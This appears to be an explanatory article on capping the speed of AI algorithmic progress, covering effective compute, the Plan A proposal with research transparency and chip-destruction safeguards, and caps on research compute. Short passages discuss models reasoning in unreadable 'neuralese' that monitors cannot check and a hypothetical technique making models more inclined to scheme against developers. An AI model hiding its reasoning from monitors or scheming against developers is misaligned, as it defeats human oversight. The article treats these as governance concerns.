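# Speed limits on AI algorithmic progress, and the dispute over what counts as a slowdown

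## How AI capability grows and where a limit could be applied

A speed limit on AI progress is a rule that lets AI systems keep improving but caps how fast they improve, or caps some input that governs that rate. Several proposals would apply the limit to research that produces better algorithms, since AI systems already do part of that research and may come to do nearly all of it. Proponents describe this as slowing AI down, but people disagree about what the resulting progress would be slower than.

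### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, names compute, data and algorithmic advances as three inputs to progress at the frontier. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and researchers usually count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models had grown 5× a year since 2020 as of November 2026. Some of that growth came from better chips, with performance per dollar rising by about 49% a year since 2023, but most came from higher spending, as the cost of training has climbed 3.5× a year.

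Algorithmic progress is whatever lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The term is a little misleading, because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts improvements in data quality and training techniques. Two examples of algorithmic progress are the move to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

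Effective compute combines the two in a single number:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used this formula to forecast how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. He illustrated the formula by suggesting that one FLOP using 2025 software might achieve as much as ten using 2020 software.

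Suppose a company trains a model this year with 10^26 FLOP. Next year it uses five times the compute, and its methods are 3.5 times as efficient, so the new run has 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 times the effective compute. If a government instead capped each training run's physical compute at 10^26 FLOP and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 3.5-fold in the first year and about 12-fold over two years. A limit on the size of training runs therefore still allows a good deal of progress, unless it also slows algorithmic improvement.

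The 3.5× figure comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The paper measures capability by "time horizon", a metric from the evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, the paper compares small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family are trained with nearly the same methods, so the differences between them show how much extra compute raises capability when algorithms stay the same. Gains in frontier models beyond what compute can explain are then used to estimate algorithmic progress.

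Other methods give different estimates. One is to pick a capability level and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it has fallen across models released over the years. Another is to fit a statistical model to capability scores, training compute and release dates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this and estimated about 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50× across families of models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) started from the falling price of running models, included only open models to control for competition, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and got about 3×. Anson Ho, reviewing the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gave a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" because companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks stop being useful within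 a few years, and there is almost no public data on the later stages of training. The 3.5× figure is therefore usable for illustration, but it is towards the low end.

Some innovations help more at larger scale. Ho cites experiments in which a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds generally, part of measured algorithmic progress comes from a few old ideas becoming more useful as training runs grow, and limiting compute would slow that progress too. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, though, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating them across five orders of magnitude.

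### Research compute and the feedback loop

Developers find better algorithms largely through experiments, which require chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs for its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Researchers cannot skip the larger experiments, because many ideas that look good in a small model fail in a big one.

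Whitfill and his co-authors put this dependence into an equation borrowed from the economics of innovation. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and E for the compute a company spends on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder ideas get to find as the easy ones run out. After a short adjustment, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, E, so halving the growth of E also halves the growth of efficiency. The equation leaves out researchers, both human and artificial. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this omission is contestable and that it rules out, by assumption, runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips.

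Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the research labour that Whitfill's equation omits. An AI system that can do AI research helps to build a better system, which does more research. Tadepalli finds that this loop can sustain itself without new chips or people only if the share of research tasks AI can perform and the amount of research each unit of compute yields on those tasks both grow quickly enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it cannot do limit progress, and if it only becomes able to do more tasks, a fixed stock of chips leaves less compute for each one. A self-sustaining "software intelligence explosion" occurred in 49% of his simulations.

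A weaker version of the loop already operates. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days. A year later the figure was about 8%, which Epoch AI interprets as a sign of help from AI. This evidence covers software engineering in one project, and writing code is only part of finding a better algorithm.

### Six places to apply a limit

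Chips come first in the chain. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), so a government could track new chips considerably more easily than those already sold. Compute also suits regulation because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) emphasises, inspectors can measure it and few companies have much of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) had earlier argued that control over compute could help regulators see what developers are doing and enforce prohibitions. The drawback is that fewer chips or data centres would limit every use of AI, including ordinary customer use and specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

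A rule on training runs is narrower. In the regime Barnett describes, states prohibit any run above a set number of FLOP and monitor all large clusters of chips. Training is a good point to apply a limit because it is conspicuous. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, but only a few to run. However, algorithmic progress weakens the threshold by reducing the compute needed to train an equally capable model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. To keep the threshold effective, a government would have to lower it repeatedly or restrain the research as well.

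Limits on R&D compute restrict research through its main physical input. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the Substack writer felipecalerof considers them the closest option to a speed brake. They are harder to police than a rule on training runs because the compute is spread over many jobs and a company could pass off experiments as inference (running finished models for customers). Some work, such as generating synthetic data, can be hard to classify even when a company reports it honestly.

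A government could instead restrict the AI tools that researchers use. Plan A, a July 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Enforcing this would mean monitoring inference, because an automated researcher is a trained model being run. Barnett sees two ways to do this, either detecting forbidden workloads or verifying that chips run only approved models. Either method could extend monitoring to quite small clusters.

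Limits could also apply to researchers and what they publish. Barnett discusses tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He notes that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier at present, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Laboratories and journals could also withhold results that help others catch up. These measures become much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

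Deployment, the release of models to users, is the last point where a limit could be applied, and a limit there affects capability least directly. A tax on AI output might slow the displacement of workers, but it would affect capability mainly by reducing the revenue that companies reinvest in research.

At each of these points a government also has to choose an instrument:

- A cap sets a maximum quantity, such as the FLOP a company may spend on R&D in a year. The maximum can rise on a schedule.
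- A tax puts a price on each unit and leaves the company to decide how much to use.
- A minimum allocation requires a company to devote at least some share of its compute to a stated purpose, such as safety research or serving customers. It limits capability research only by shrinking what is left over.
- A prohibition bars an activity outright, either everywhere or above a threshold.

felipecalerof would choose between the first two according to the shape of the harm. Where damage jumps once some quantity passes a certain level, a cap fits better, because the government needs to be sure of the quantity. Where damage rises smoothly, a tax lets the most valuable uses continue. A cap leaves the cost to industry uncertain and a tax leaves the amount of slowing uncertain. A tax at a fixed rate also weakens with time, as better methods make each FLOP worth more to the company that buys it.

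### Slower than the forecast, or slower than today

A pause halts capability gains above some level, for a fixed or open-ended period. In practice, a speed limit whose cap rises slowly enough is hard to tell from a pause, and Barnett finds that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow AI development as to stop it. Some writers now prefer the term "pacing", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed.

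The baseline, or default trajectory, is the path that forecasters expect AI progress to follow if nobody imposes a limit. A relative slowdown is progress slower than that baseline, whatever its actual speed. An absolute slowdown is progress slower than its current or recent speed.

A rule can slow AI progress relative to a forecast without slowing it relative to today. Suppose effective compute now grows 17.5× a year, as in the example above, and automated research is forecast to raise that to 100×. A rule that held growth to 30× would be a large relative slowdown, but AI would still be improving faster than it ever had. Only a rule that held growth below 17.5× would be an absolute slowdown. Much of the later argument is over which comparison is right.

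### Two early appeals, 2022 and 2023

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace complained that people worried about extinction from AI had hardly considered trying to slow it. They would agree not to speed AI up, she wrote, and then drop the subject. She used "slowing down" broadly, to cover slower progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to particular categories of work until researchers could be confident they were safe.

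Her main argument was that societies commonly restrain technology. They had held back human cloning, nuclear energy and much medical research over safety or ethics, despite the money or lives at stake. The possible actions she listed included reducing the supply of compute, persuading researchers to decline dangerous work, and changing how journals publish. Her precedent for changing publication was the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues, who limited the spread of nuclear research in the 1940s to avoid helping Germany. She said she had no strong view on whether anyone should take such steps, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

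Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

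The letter also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", which would be a speed limit. The signatories said the time had come, but asked for a pause instead. They said they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and their threshold applied to the training of large models. A laboratory that complied could have kept looking for better algorithms in smaller experiments throughout the six months.

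## The case for holding back algorithms while computing power grows

Plan A proposes nearly the opposite of the 2023 open letter. The plan would let the world's stock of AI compute grow roughly ten-thousandfold between 2030 and 2040 while holding back the methods that get more out of each chip.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) from 2030 to 2040. A new US president takes office in 2029, learns that AI systems are about to start improving themselves very quickly, and makes a deal with China. Compute-intensive AI research stops for about six months that year. The two governments build a mutual inspection system over 2029 and 2030, and other countries then join them in a "Consortium".

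Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, gave its principles in an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. Governments should buy time by ruling out intelligence explosions, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep the new build-up of compute reversible in case the deal fails. Each country, rather than a single world regulator, would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did.

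### Why the authors prefer more chips to better algorithms

The argument begins with cheating. Suppose a government signs the deal but hides some chips for a secret AI project. What the project can achieve depends on two quantities:

covert effective compute = hidden chips × algorithmic efficiency available to the project

A better algorithm helps a secret project as soon as the project learns of it, no matter who discovered it, while a new chip in an inspected data centre does not help the project at all.

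Chips are also hard to hide. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan, explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The few companies that design and make AI chips are all in the US, China or countries under their influence. Most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much power as a power station supplies, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. The plan estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each side would then move its chips to licensed sites and let the other side's auditors in.

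Controls on computing hardware don't work on algorithms, because algorithms are information. A new network design can fit in a short paper or in one researcher's memory, and inspectors can't take it back once a secret project has it.

Romeo Dean, another co-author, quantified the danger in an episode of Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*. He guessed that algorithms now improve about 10× a year, which would amount to a 100,000-fold gain over five years. If all those improvements leaked, a hidden project with 0.1% of the world's original chips would have 100 times the effective compute that the whole world had at the start. At 2× a year, the same project would have only about 3% of the original total. Dean added that at the faster rate, governments might even have to worry about people linking consumer hardware together.

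Plan A's second reason for holding back algorithms is safety. Today's leading models reason in written words, a "chain of thought" that people and monitoring software can read. Developers might get more from each chip by letting models reason in strings of internal numbers, called "neuralese", which nobody can read. With plenty of chips, they can instead build a larger model that reasons in words. Tom Davidson criticises Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, but he agrees that this is a big advantage.

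In the discussion after the plan's release, the AI Futures Project said that some algorithmic progress would continue and that this was fine. Alignment research, the work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, probably cannot succeed without producing some of this progress as a side effect.

The reasoning is weaker if algorithms improve in leaps. One commenter in that discussion feared that a single discovery could make AI superhuman on modest hardware, in which case counting chips would achieve little. Another pointed out that such a discovery would do more harm under Plan A than under a limit on chips, because there would be far more chips to run it on.

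A defender of the plan's modelling answered this worry in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses. The defender argued that sudden leaps to methods that need much less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that people have long tried and failed to build brain-like systems. The defender would worry more if there were reason to think that Plan A would greatly increase the effort put into finding such methods. The scenario seems to include such a reason, because in Alexander's account billions of AI systems at the level of top human geniuses work on alignment from the mid-2030s. They would work under close monitoring, but monitors would have to recognise a dangerous idea before it spread.

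In the same comments, the modellers estimate that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. They put the chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then at more like 50%.

### How governments would set the pace

The main control is a ceiling on capability that rises over time. Existing companies would keep training models, but in monitored data centres, and the US and China would raise the ceiling together at the same rate. In the scenario, they raise it quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

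Alexander gives several reasons for not raising it too slowly. Arms-control agreements tend to fail, and he cites New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. A secret project with the untraced 1.5% of chips would become dangerous after a little over a decade. Ordinary technical progress would eventually let a university's computers train what now takes a data centre the size of a city. He concludes that governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Dean made a similar point to Reserve, that every year under the deal carries some risk of collapse, so it may be wise to accept slightly faster progress and get the benefits earlier.

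A capability ceiling does not specify which methods companies may use to reach it, and governments would decide that case by case. Each government could see the others' research, object to something in it and negotiate a ban. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, lists the kinds of decision they would face, such as whether to allow a new architecture that learns from less data but is also easier to interpret, or whether a line of safety research is worth the capability it would add. Companies could still study a banned method, but they would have to publish their findings and could not use it.

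Plan A favors regulating through markets where possible. For several other quantities it proposes cap-and-trade, in which governments fix a total and companies buy and sell shares of it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to one of the plan's critics, concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way. This is partly because algorithmic progress is hard to measure. An inspector can count chips or FLOP, but algorithmic progress has no agreed unit, and Anson Ho's estimate of its current speed had an interval of 2× to 50× a year. A regulator who wanted to hold it to 2× would struggle to tell whether companies had complied.

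Governments would also steer research towards improvements that are of little use to a secret project. A huge library of practice tasks for training models, or software closely fitted to one kind of chip, is much harder to copy than a new architecture or a better optimisation method, which anyone can copy from a description. Some methods are useful only with enormous amounts of compute, which a secret project would not have.

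### Total research transparency

People worried about AI safety have usually favoured secrecy, reasoning that unpublished ideas spread more slowly. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of Plan A, told Reserve that this was historically a big mistake. Plan A would make nearly all frontier AI research public at once, which it calls total research transparency.

The proposal depends on separating two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, whose ordinary conversations can stay private. R&D data centres train new models and run experiments, and outsiders can see almost everything that happens in them. The exceptions are model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), some datasets and some training settings, which go into a sealed database that no person can view directly. Code, prompts and the AI systems' reasoning go into a second database. Anyone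 can request material from it, and whatever leaves the building becomes public. Anyone can also buy compute in the R&D data centres and run experiments on the newest models.

To protect the model weights, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, or about 86 gigabytes a day. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would use the entire channel for nearly twelve days, and a copy of all the traffic would be on the open internet.

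Publication is supposed to slow research by making discoveries less profitable. At present a company's main advantage over its rivals is its better algorithms, so each has a strong reason to look for more. If every rival sees a discovery immediately, the company that paid for it gains much less.

The supplement uses the example of neuralese. Many researchers agree that losing readable chains of thought to it would be a shame, but each company has a reason to explore it in case a rival gets there first. If all research were public, a company could leave neuralese alone, because it would immediately see a rival making a serious attempt. If only government auditors could see the research, companies would again have a reason to explore neuralese, and any company that had started would also have a reason to persuade its government that the method was harmless. The supplement describes the effect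 of public research on incentives as a "second layer of defense" behind direct regulation.

The drawback is that secret projects can read the published work too. The supplement compares total transparency with two tighter arrangements. In "filtered transparency", researchers and chips sit inside a guarded perimeter, but auditors' redacted reports, finished models and the researchers themselves can leave. In "algorithmic security", the researchers have to stay inside as well. The supplement's very rough guesses are that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security.

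How much these differences matter depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the percentages are shares of the orders of magnitude gained, and a secret project has 0.1% of the world's starting compute. After five years its effective compute, as a share of the world's starting total, would be:

| Arrangement | Share leaked | If algorithms improve 10× a year | If algorithms improve 2× a year |
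|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 224% | 1.0% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 22% | 0.5% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

If algorithms improve 10× a year, openness makes the secret project more than 400 times as powerful as it would be under the strictest secrecy. At 2× a year, the difference is about sixfold, and the project stays small either way. The authors doubt that anyone could achieve the strictest secrecy, so they rely mainly on having fewer discoveries to leak. Total transparency therefore makes sense only alongside a working limit on algorithmic progress.

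They accept the leaks because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Publication would let academics and rival companies check claims about which methods are safe. Without it, the officials who decide would have to rely on experts at the companies they regulate, who have a conflict of interest. Larsen would not want the US to publish on its own, since that would help trailing competitors and the US would get nothing in return.

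One commenter objected that the policy is hard to undo. A later government could repeal the publication rule, but it could not make the published results secret again. This fits poorly with the paper's principle of reversibility, which it applies mainly to chips.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The first draft of Plan A had no special provision for the deal collapsing. Larsen told Reserve that the authors then ran war games, exercises in which people play the governments and companies. The deal kept breaking down after a few years, often after a new president had come to power. By then the world had far more chips than when the deal began, so the race that followed was faster than the one the deal had prevented. This is the overhang problem, and Plan A makes it worse by encouraging compute to grow.

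The authors estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion five or six times as fast. Taking the lower figure, that is roughly:

speed ∝ compute^0.7

A hundredfold increase in compute would then multiply the speed by 25, so the explosion in Larsen's example would take 10 days instead of 250. Davidson extends the calculation to 2040, citing the paper's own projection that compute will grow about 5× a year until 2033 and more slowly afterwards, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. An intelligence explosion that began in 2040 would run about 600 times as fast, and a year's progress would take less than a day.

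The later figure, a 600-fold speed-up, is hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment has to run for a week, more chips will not shorten it. Such delays would reduce a 600-fold speed-up much more than a 25-fold one, but even a 25-fold speed-up would leave governments very little time to react.

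Under one proposal, called mutually assured compute destruction, the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the US. If the deal collapsed, each country would expect the other to seize its chips, so it would destroy them first.

Under the preferred method, chips would stop working unless they received fresh digital keys from both governments every few hours. Dean said governments could rely on this only if both sides were extremely confident that nobody could tamper with the mechanism. As a backup, each country would station its own personnel in its data centres with acid or small explosives. Both would keep a reserve of chips at home in about the same proportions as before the deal, so that neither could gain by joining and then leaving.

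Davidson doubts that any of this would work in time. A cheat might need only days to finish an intelligence explosion, or to copy the weights and new algorithms to another site, so inspectors would have to detect the violation and act almost immediately. The cheat could meanwhile disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to defend its data centres.

Davidson worries most about whether the other country would choose to act. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would here stop each side from enforcing the deal. If the US cheated, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. Chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, and by the mid-2030s these would make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up weaker relative to the US. In the scenario, it has about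 half as much compute as the US by 2040, but the reserves at home preserve the older balance, in which it had a tenth as much. Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would strike without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but a false alarm far more damaging.

Destroying chips would also leave the algorithms untouched. By the time of a collapse, the Consortium might have published and banned many powerful methods, and a cheat could start using all of them at once. Davidson leans towards starting instead with a limit on chips and slow progress in algorithms, though he is unsure which approach is safer.

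In the release discussion, the AI Futures Project said that its preference for compute is conditional on a reversible deal with assured destruction of chips. If governments would not destroy the chips, the extra compute becomes a hazard. The modellers give even odds of collapse or serious decay, which makes this a central weakness of the plan.

### Whether publication would slow research

Several critics think that publishing everything would speed up algorithmic progress. Nevin Freeman, Reserve's chief executive, raised this objection with Larsen and Dean in the podcast. He argued that talented researchers enjoy solving problems and want other people to know they did it. DeepMind and OpenAI published many papers in their early years, and Freeman thinks they had to allow this to attract such people. In his view, total transparency would recreate academic publishing inside extremely well-funded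 companies, which would still want good products and could use each other's ideas without having to develop them.

The case has some historical support. A commenter in the release discussion noted that Google freely published the Transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success. The commenter would do the opposite of Plan A and make it a serious crime to pass on advanced AI research without authorisation, citing American wartime and postwar controls on radar as a precedent. The authors replied that such restrictions would probably damage the public's ability to judge AI risks, in addition to the usual harms of restricting speech, but they were open to a stricter plan if there were the political will for it. Another participant warned that if American and Chinese officials shared the secrets between themselves, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm,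 and either could run it in secret.

Publication spreads each discovery further, which speeds up algorithmic progress, but it also reduces the money companies can make from discoveries, which weakens their incentive to invest in research. The AI Futures Project calls the lost investment "a feature, not a bug". Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which effect would be larger. The Transformer is an example of a published idea that transformed a field, but it is not evidence of how much companies would have spent on research if they had been unable to keep anything secret. One critic thought the loss of incentive would be smaller than claimed, because a company that moves first can profit before its rivals catch up.

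Another commenter expected companies to turn to research that rivals cannot use, for instance because it depends on a company's own data or hardware. The plan favours such research because secret projects could not use it either. But a method that rivals cannot copy gives a company a private advantage, and such advantages drive companies to race. The more successfully governments steered research towards these methods, the less publication would weaken the incentive to race.

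Dean found Freeman's objection plausible and largely accepted it. He said that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation, and that regulating well would be "extremely hard".

### Whether regulators could hold algorithms back

A commenter in the release discussion imagined how the regulation might work in practice. In this scenario, India's leading AI company publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its model smoother to use. The Indian regulator, known for leniency, approves it. Some academics sense that the model has also become smarter, although standard benchmarks don't directly show it. The paper is too vague for them to reconstruct what the company did.

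They write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about a biased European model, an overly persuasive Brazilian one and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. Nobody wants a diplomatic fight over the matter, because no catastrophe has followed.

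A month later, researchers find signs that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme, that is, to deceive their developers while pursuing their own goals. After another month, the American regulator asks the president to press for a worldwide reversal, but he is busy with a war in the Middle East and a speech about the fish.

The commenter concluded that bureaucracy would slow companies somewhat and that regulators would have some success in favouring safer research. But the commenter did not think governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than about twofold this way, and expected the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage. The commenter had much more confidence in governments' ability to control chips and factories, because they are physical objects.

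The twofold figure is a judgement, not a calculation. Full transparency would also reduce one of the story's difficulties, because outsiders could examine the company's code and logs instead of depending on a vague paper. It might not remove the difficulty entirely, because the improvement in the story comes from a dataset, and some datasets would stay in the sealed database.

In the story, the academics suspected something early on, and most of the delay came afterwards, while officials worked out whether it mattered and whom to confront. More outside scrutiny would send more reports to the same 200 people. The commenter accepted that AI assistants might help them but doubted that this would fix the dysfunction. If a company needed approval before using a new method, the delay would fall on the company, and the authors want developers to show in advance that their work is reasonably safe.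 But each country would judge its own companies, and the Indian regulator in the story had already given its approval.

If the twofold estimate is about right, regulation would still gain a useful amount of time. Halving the pace of a 10×-a-year trend leaves growth of about 3.2× a year, so a secret project would need ten years to make the gains it would otherwise make in five. A deal that began in 2030 would then reach the 224% in the table in 2040, the year the plan would let superintelligence go ahead. The margin would be smaller if automated researchers had already pushed the trend above 10×. Dean told Reserve that governments unable to keep algorithmic progress low enough would have to search harder for hidden chips or, failing that, start planning their exit from the deal.

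## The case for rationing the compute and AI tools used in research

Hidden chips and secret projects matter much less when a government regulates only the companies on its own territory. American officials already know which companies work at the frontier. They could send in auditors, protect employees who report violations, and prosecute executives who lie. Several proposals therefore start without an international deal and would ration either the compute American companies use for AI research experiments or the AI models that help design and run those experiments.

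Rationing inputs also avoids the difficulty Plan A has in measuring algorithmic progress, because an auditor can count FLOP and can usually find out which model a researcher used.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) was the earliest of these proposals and required no government involvement. It asked companies to write a speed limit into their responsible scaling policies, the documents in which they promise particular safeguards before they build more capable models. A company would work out how fast it could safely improve its AI under its current procedures, then commit to going no faster. Forethought suggested no figure because the safe speed would depend on those procedures.

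It gave mostly practical reasons. A company that tests its models every few months could miss a dangerous ability if the models improved several-fold between tests. Employees who see the company break its own policy need time to speak up. A published limit would also give rivals less reason to rush, by reassuring them that nobody was about to leap ahead.

Companies could write a new policy with a higher limit, or exceed the existing one if keeping to it meant falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The second option is risky without an outside judge, because two companies could each declare the other reckless and both speed up. Forethought separately wanted a responsible outside organisation to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, and the same organisation could judge claims about rivals. Forethought gave outside approval a higher priority than the speed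 limit.

The limit was one of several safeguards that a company would need once a warning sign appeared. Forethought considered AI very dangerous if it could triple a company's pace of software progress, and wanted the warning to come at a doubling. The warning sign would be three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less. For a company that used to halve its training requirements every year, that would mean an eightfold reduction. Companies would take measurements every two months. To judge whether AI had caused the acceleration, they would also survey staff and run randomised trials of employees working with and without AI. A company that saw the warning sign before it had the safeguards would pause.

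A sudden advance could put a company past the alarm threshold before anyone noticed, so Forethought proposed a second test of perhaps ten research tasks. If a new model could not do five of them on its own, the company could argue that the model would not speed up research much.

The usefulness of the first alarm depends on how well companies can measure the pace of algorithmic progress. *AI accelerating AI progress*, a slide deck that presents the same scheme, estimates that pace at about 2.5× a year over the previous decade. Doubling it would mean 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25× a year, the threshold for the alarm. Among recent estimates, 3× and 3.5× would not trigger the alarm, 6× would fall just short, and Anson Ho's best guess of 10× would already have triggered it. These estimates use different methods from the older one, so they are poor evidence that anyone has reached the threshold. But a company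 that could choose its own method could probably find one that didn't trigger the alarm.

Release dates are much easier to check, since anyone can see them. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that companies agree on a minimum gap between their frontier releases. They might lengthen it by two weeks after each release until it reached 12 or 24 weeks, and use the time for safety tests. But a company could keep the agreement while building better models in private and using them for research. The public would then know less about the frontier, which might move just as fast.

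Any voluntary limit also has to hold up under competition. Anthropic filed for a public sale of its shares in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the filing that the company would accept outside evaluators on its premises but would not limit its pace alone, and that it wanted any further measures to cover the whole industry. A government rule would meet that condition, at least among American companies.

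### A yearly cap on research compute

The main part of felipecalerof's proposed rule is an annual cap on the total compute each company may devote to R&D. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each additional block of research compute more expensive than the last, and smaller developers would pay no tax.

Suppose a company's cap is 100 units of compute. The first 50 are untaxed, the next 25 are taxed at 25% of their cost, and the last 25 are taxed at 100%. A company that used its whole allowance would pay 31% in tax on top of its compute bill. Compute for the last experiments would cost double, so the company would run them only if it expected them to be worth at least twice the price of the compute before tax. The company would choose which experiments to drop, so no official would have to judge their merits.

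A separate cap on the size of single training runs would prevent a company from putting its entire research allowance into one run and getting a large jump in capability from scale alone. The cap would also take effect immediately, whereas limits on R&D would take a while to slow progress.

Companies could earn a higher R&D cap by getting a safety case approved. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a company can manage faster progress. Safety research would then earn companies more research compute. A regulator could not enforce this layer by counting, as it could the others, and companies would focus most of their lobbying on it because approval would be so valuable to them.

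felipecalerof wants regulators to be able to tighten or loosen all of this as evidence comes in, so that most of the extra time falls in the "critical window" when preparation does the most good. Officials may be too slow for that. One remedy is a set of automatic circuit-breakers that tighten the limits when some measurement passes a threshold. Another is a schedule, fixed in advance, that applies unless someone overrides it.

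### What counts as research

An R&D cap gives companies a reason to make their research look small. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million to develop. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), that figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that served as V3's teacher and gave it much of its ability. The paper proposes counting everything a developer spends on making a model, including data preparation, teacher models and abandoned versions.

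felipecalerof would likewise count every FLOP, including those in failed runs. A company-wide total also settles a question that troubles Casper and colleagues, who write about thresholds for individual projects. They are unsure how to treat basic research that may help several later models. Under a company-wide cap it counts once, and nobody has to assign it to a particular model.

The two proposals differ on whether to count money as well as compute. felipecalerof prefers FLOP alone, because spending and processor hours are easier to manipulate and would affect companies unevenly. Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute. A company can avoid a compute limit by paying people to write training data instead of having a model generate it, and a company that buys services from an outside supplier may know exactly what it paid but not how much compute was used. The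 case for counting money is weaker for a speed limit, because human-written data is slow and expensive to produce, so a company that switched to it would be slowing down, at least in part. The argument about outside suppliers still applies, and an auditor could use invoices to check a company's FLOP count.

Splitting a company in two would double its allowance unless the regulator added related companies together, as felipecalerof recommends. Casper and colleagues count separate legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. They also address the case where a company publishes a half-finished model and then builds on it, because openly available models would normally be exempt from the count. Regulators could close this loophole by counting anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so. Informal cooperation would be harder to catch, because there would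 be no contract to find.

Auditors would also have to look for research relabelled as inference. Companies already track their compute closely, so auditors could use their internal records. They could also take all the compute a company owns, subtract what it says it uses to serve customers, and compare the remainder with the research it has declared. This would catch a company that left research out of its accounts, but not one that inflated its inference figure. The backstop helps here, because a large training run is hard to disguise.

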